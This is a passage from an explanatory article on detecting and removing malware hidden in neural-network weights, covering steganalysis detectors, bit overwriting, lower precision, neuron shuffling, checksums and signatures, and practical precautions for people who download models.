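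One version of the detector measured how well a second network, trained on clean models, could reconstruct the weights. With all 23 mantissa bits overwritten, its best classifier was right 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the task the models had learned. With 22 bits it was right 61% to 82% of the time, and with 21 it was close to guessing. A version that used the raw weights did better and was consistently accurate from 18 bits upwards. Half substitution overwrites 16 bits, so even this version could not reliably detect it.

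At ten bits, one of the classifiers was right only 25% to 34% of the time, considerably worse than guessing. This was probably because every doctored model had a nearly identical clean version, and if the classifier had seen that version in training, it labeled the doctored model clean too. The researchers had also hoped to build one detector that worked on any model, but they had to build a separate one for each architecture.

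Their second detector, *Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024), did much better. It splits each float32 weight into its four bytes and treats every byte as a greyscale pixel. The bytes from each position form one picture, and the detector places the four pictures side by side and shrinks the result to a fixed size. A neural network then learns to group pictures of clean models separately from those of doctored ones, and a new model gets the label of the closer group. Training took only six models, three clean ones and their doctored copies, compared with about 40,000 for the earlier approach.

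The better of the detector's two versions made no mistakes on well-known networks with up to ten million weights when six or more bits of each weight had been overwritten. On networks with up to 100 million weights, which were larger than any it had trained on, it was at least 70% accurate when six or more bits had been overwritten and made no mistakes at 16 or more. These results suggest that half substitution, the best of the EvilModel methods, is detectable when the payload fills a whole image classifier.

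The evidence has other limits. Gilkarov and Dubin tested the detector only on image classifiers, and those with hidden payloads carried data in every weight, whereas a 20 MB payload takes up just 4% of a VGG19. The detector works only on float32 weights. The test sets contained just five small architectures and 14 large ones, too few to measure how often it raises a false alarm. The published score for the version that did best across all numbers of overwritten bits shows only that it recognized at least 70% of clean models. Even a 1% false alarm rate would mean flagging about 33,000 of the 3.3 million public repositories on Hugging Face.

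The detector also reportedly recognizes a quite different embedding method with 80% accuracy. But 13 of the 16 models in that test were doctored, so a detector that labeled every model as doctored would have scored 81%.

### Destroying a payload without finding it

A defender can also destroy a payload without knowing whether there is one. The model tolerates small changes to its weights, as the EvilModel experiments showed, but a program usually breaks when its bytes change. Altering the weights slightly should therefore break the payload without doing much harm to the model.

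Wang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model to destroy a hidden payload, but fine-tuning changes only the weights being trained. People often freeze most of a network and retrain only the last few layers, which leaves a payload in a frozen layer intact. For example, the malware in AlexNet's frozen layer was unchanged after the retraining described earlier. A popular way of fine-tuning language models also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Some later embedding schemes add error correction so that the payload survives fine-tuning even where the weights do change.

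In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with six other defences. They hid two malware samples in the lowest 19 bits of the weights of four transformers, applied each defence, and counted how many payload bits were still correct. A result of 50% means the payload is completely destroyed, since random bits are correct half the time. Fine-tuning on 256 examples for up to 500 steps left more than 50% of the bits correct. Adding random noise gave very uneven results.

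That standard is stricter than EvilModel requires. Its payloads have no error correction, so a program may fail if even a small fraction of its bits are wrong. Fine-tuning every layer would probably disable most payloads, though a plain script can still work after some damage.

Three of the seven defences did reach 50%. One rounded every weight to eight bits and converted it back. The other two, including the researchers' own method, GrayShield, overwrote the low-order bits with a pattern unrelated to the payload. Overwriting reliably destroys whatever those bits held, because a replaced bit keeps no trace of its old value. GrayShield needed no training data, and it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point because, like the attack, it changes only bits that have little effect on the model's output. It protects only the bits it overwrites, which in the main tests were the lowest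 19 of each weight in the transformers' central layers. By default, it skips the first and last layers.

#### Lower precision

Converting a float32 model to bfloat16 destroys a payload hidden by half substitution, because it drops the two bytes of each weight that the method fills. The example weight from the earlier sections, stored as BC 40 B7 63, becomes BC 41 after rounding, which changes its value from −0.01176 to −0.01178. The three-byte methods lose two-thirds of their payload, and the rest is unusable.

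Wang and colleagues noticed that two bytes per weight were enough for their models and urged the makers of machine-learning frameworks to lower the default precision. Many language models now come in 16-bit formats for speed and memory. But converting a model to lower precision only removes a payload that is already in the file, and an attacker can still write one into a model already in a 16-bit format.

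### Reordering the neurons

Another defence changes where the file stores the weights but not their values. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a defender can shuffle them as long as they reorder the next layer's weights to match.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A has the weights 3 and −1, and neuron B has 1 and 4. The output neuron multiplies A's result by 2 and B's by −1. There are no biases, and the hidden neurons pass on positive totals unchanged. For the inputs 2 and 1, A gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and B gives 1 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 6, so the output is 2 × 5 − 1 × 6 = 4.

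Now swap the two neurons, together with the two weights that the output neuron applies to them. The output is −1 × 6 + 2 × 5, which is still 4, and it stays the same for any other inputs. But if the low-order bits of the six weights spelled out a word, one letter per weight, the word is now scrambled:

| | Weights in the order of the file | Hidden letters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 3, −1, 1, 4, 2, −1 | S E C R E T |
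| After the swap | 1, 4, 3, −1, −1, 2 | C R S E T E |

Two neurons have only two possible orders, but ten have over 3.6 million, and a layer of 4,096 has far more than anyone could try. Reordering the neurons as a defence requires no training data and doesn't depend on which bits of a weight carry the payload.

*Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to fully connected and convolutional networks. A month later, *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) extended it to a language model. NeuPerm moves all the weights of VGG11 and 80% of those of ResNet50, but only about 60% of those of Llama-3.2-1B. Many modern networks add the outputs of different layers together, and the sums are correct only if those layers keep their neurons in the same order, so NeuPerm leaves such layers partly or wholly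 unchanged.

Wood and Stringer closed this gap in September 2026. In a language model, all layers read from and add to one shared list of numbers. They shuffle that list once and rearrange all the weight matrices to match, from the first layer to the last. They use only shuffles that move every number in the list.

They compared the two schemes on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, hiding payloads in one part of the model at a time and shuffling it 100 times for each test. Their own scheme removed the payload every time. NeuPerm always removed it from the feed-forward layers, which resemble the two-neuron example. It never removed it from the embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers, because it leaves them unchanged. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, it succeeded in 77% to 98% of trials, depending on the type of payload.

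The failures in the attention layers reveal a weakness in NeuPerm's mathematical argument. Gilkarov and Dubin treat the weights as if each moved independently. If they did, even a small payload would have almost no chance of staying intact. But in TinyLlama's attention layers, NeuPerm moves the weights in four large blocks. Any given block stays in place in six of the 24 possible orders, and when it does, everything inside it survives.

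Wood and Stringer tested the replacement of low-order bytes, which is effectively half substitution, though they did not test the EvilModel methods by name. They argue that fast substitution must fail for the same reason, since the receiver expects the payload in a fixed order.

#### The effect on the model

Shuffling would not change a model's answers in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama on 500 sentences from Wikipedia before and after shuffling. Its first choice for the next word or word fragment stayed the same in 98.7% of positions, compared with 97.6% after a mild and widely used form of 8-bit compression. For the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the first choice stayed the same in 97.1% of positions after shuffling. When they ran TinyLlama in float32 instead of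 bfloat16, shuffling had no measurable effect on its first choices. They did not test whether the differences affect the quality of longer answers, but the comparison with compression suggests that few users would notice.

A practical drawback is that the defender needs a tool written for the particular architecture. The tool must also read the weights without running any code that came with them.

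### Where a model comes from

These defences all change the file, so it no longer matches what the publisher released. Provenance, the record of where a file came from, is instead meant to show that nobody has changed it.

The simplest check is to compare the file's checksum, a short value calculated from the whole file, with the checksum of the original. Changing one bit of one weight changes the checksum, so this catches a payload that no steganalysis would find. The user has to get the original checksum from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who controls the download page can post a checksum that matches the malicious file.

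A digital signature solves part of this problem. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Wang and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which each model would come with a certificate and would not load without it. They also want hubs to accept uploads only from verified users.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the file is harmless. The publisher may be malicious, may have had its key stolen, or may have built the model on someone else's doctored weights. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the software used for training. Signing confirms which package a developer installed but not what the package does when it runs, and a malicious package can alter the weights before the developer signs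 the model.

#### What hubs and official lists cover

Hub scanners look mainly for known malware and for files that run code on loading. In 2023 Gilkarov and Dubin wrote that nobody was scanning for data hidden in weights, and the incidents of 2026 give little sign that this has changed. The scanners also miss some of the threats they look for. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that monitors what a computer does while it loads a model. ModelShield found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. The best scanner that only reads files caught 93% of them and froze on three.

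One of the 41 had been on the hub for three days, with 108 downloads, and none of the hub's own scanners had flagged it. It was presented as a Qwen2 model with about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 KB. Monitoring behaviour can also help detect payloads in weights, since a hidden program has to start at some point. But the tool would have to be monitoring at that moment, which in the EvilModel scenario may be long after the model has loaded.

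Official guidance treats the subject as part of a broader category, supply-chain compromise. Gilkarov and Dubin point out that this category appears in both MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. It covers everything from stolen accounts to malicious libraries, and malware in the weights is a small and so far hypothetical part of it.

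For someone who downloads models, a sensible order of precautions starts with the attacks that have actually happened:

1. Download from the original publisher's account, and check that the name is spelled correctly and the file sizes are plausible.
2. Choose safetensors files where they exist, and don't allow the model to run bundled code.
3. Compare the checksum, or verify the signature, against a value or key from the publisher's own website.
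4. If the publisher is unknown, convert the model to a lower precision or shuffle its neurons, working on an isolated computer. Then record a new checksum.
5. Run the model with no more access to files and the network than it needs, and investigate if the application that uses it starts an unexpected program.
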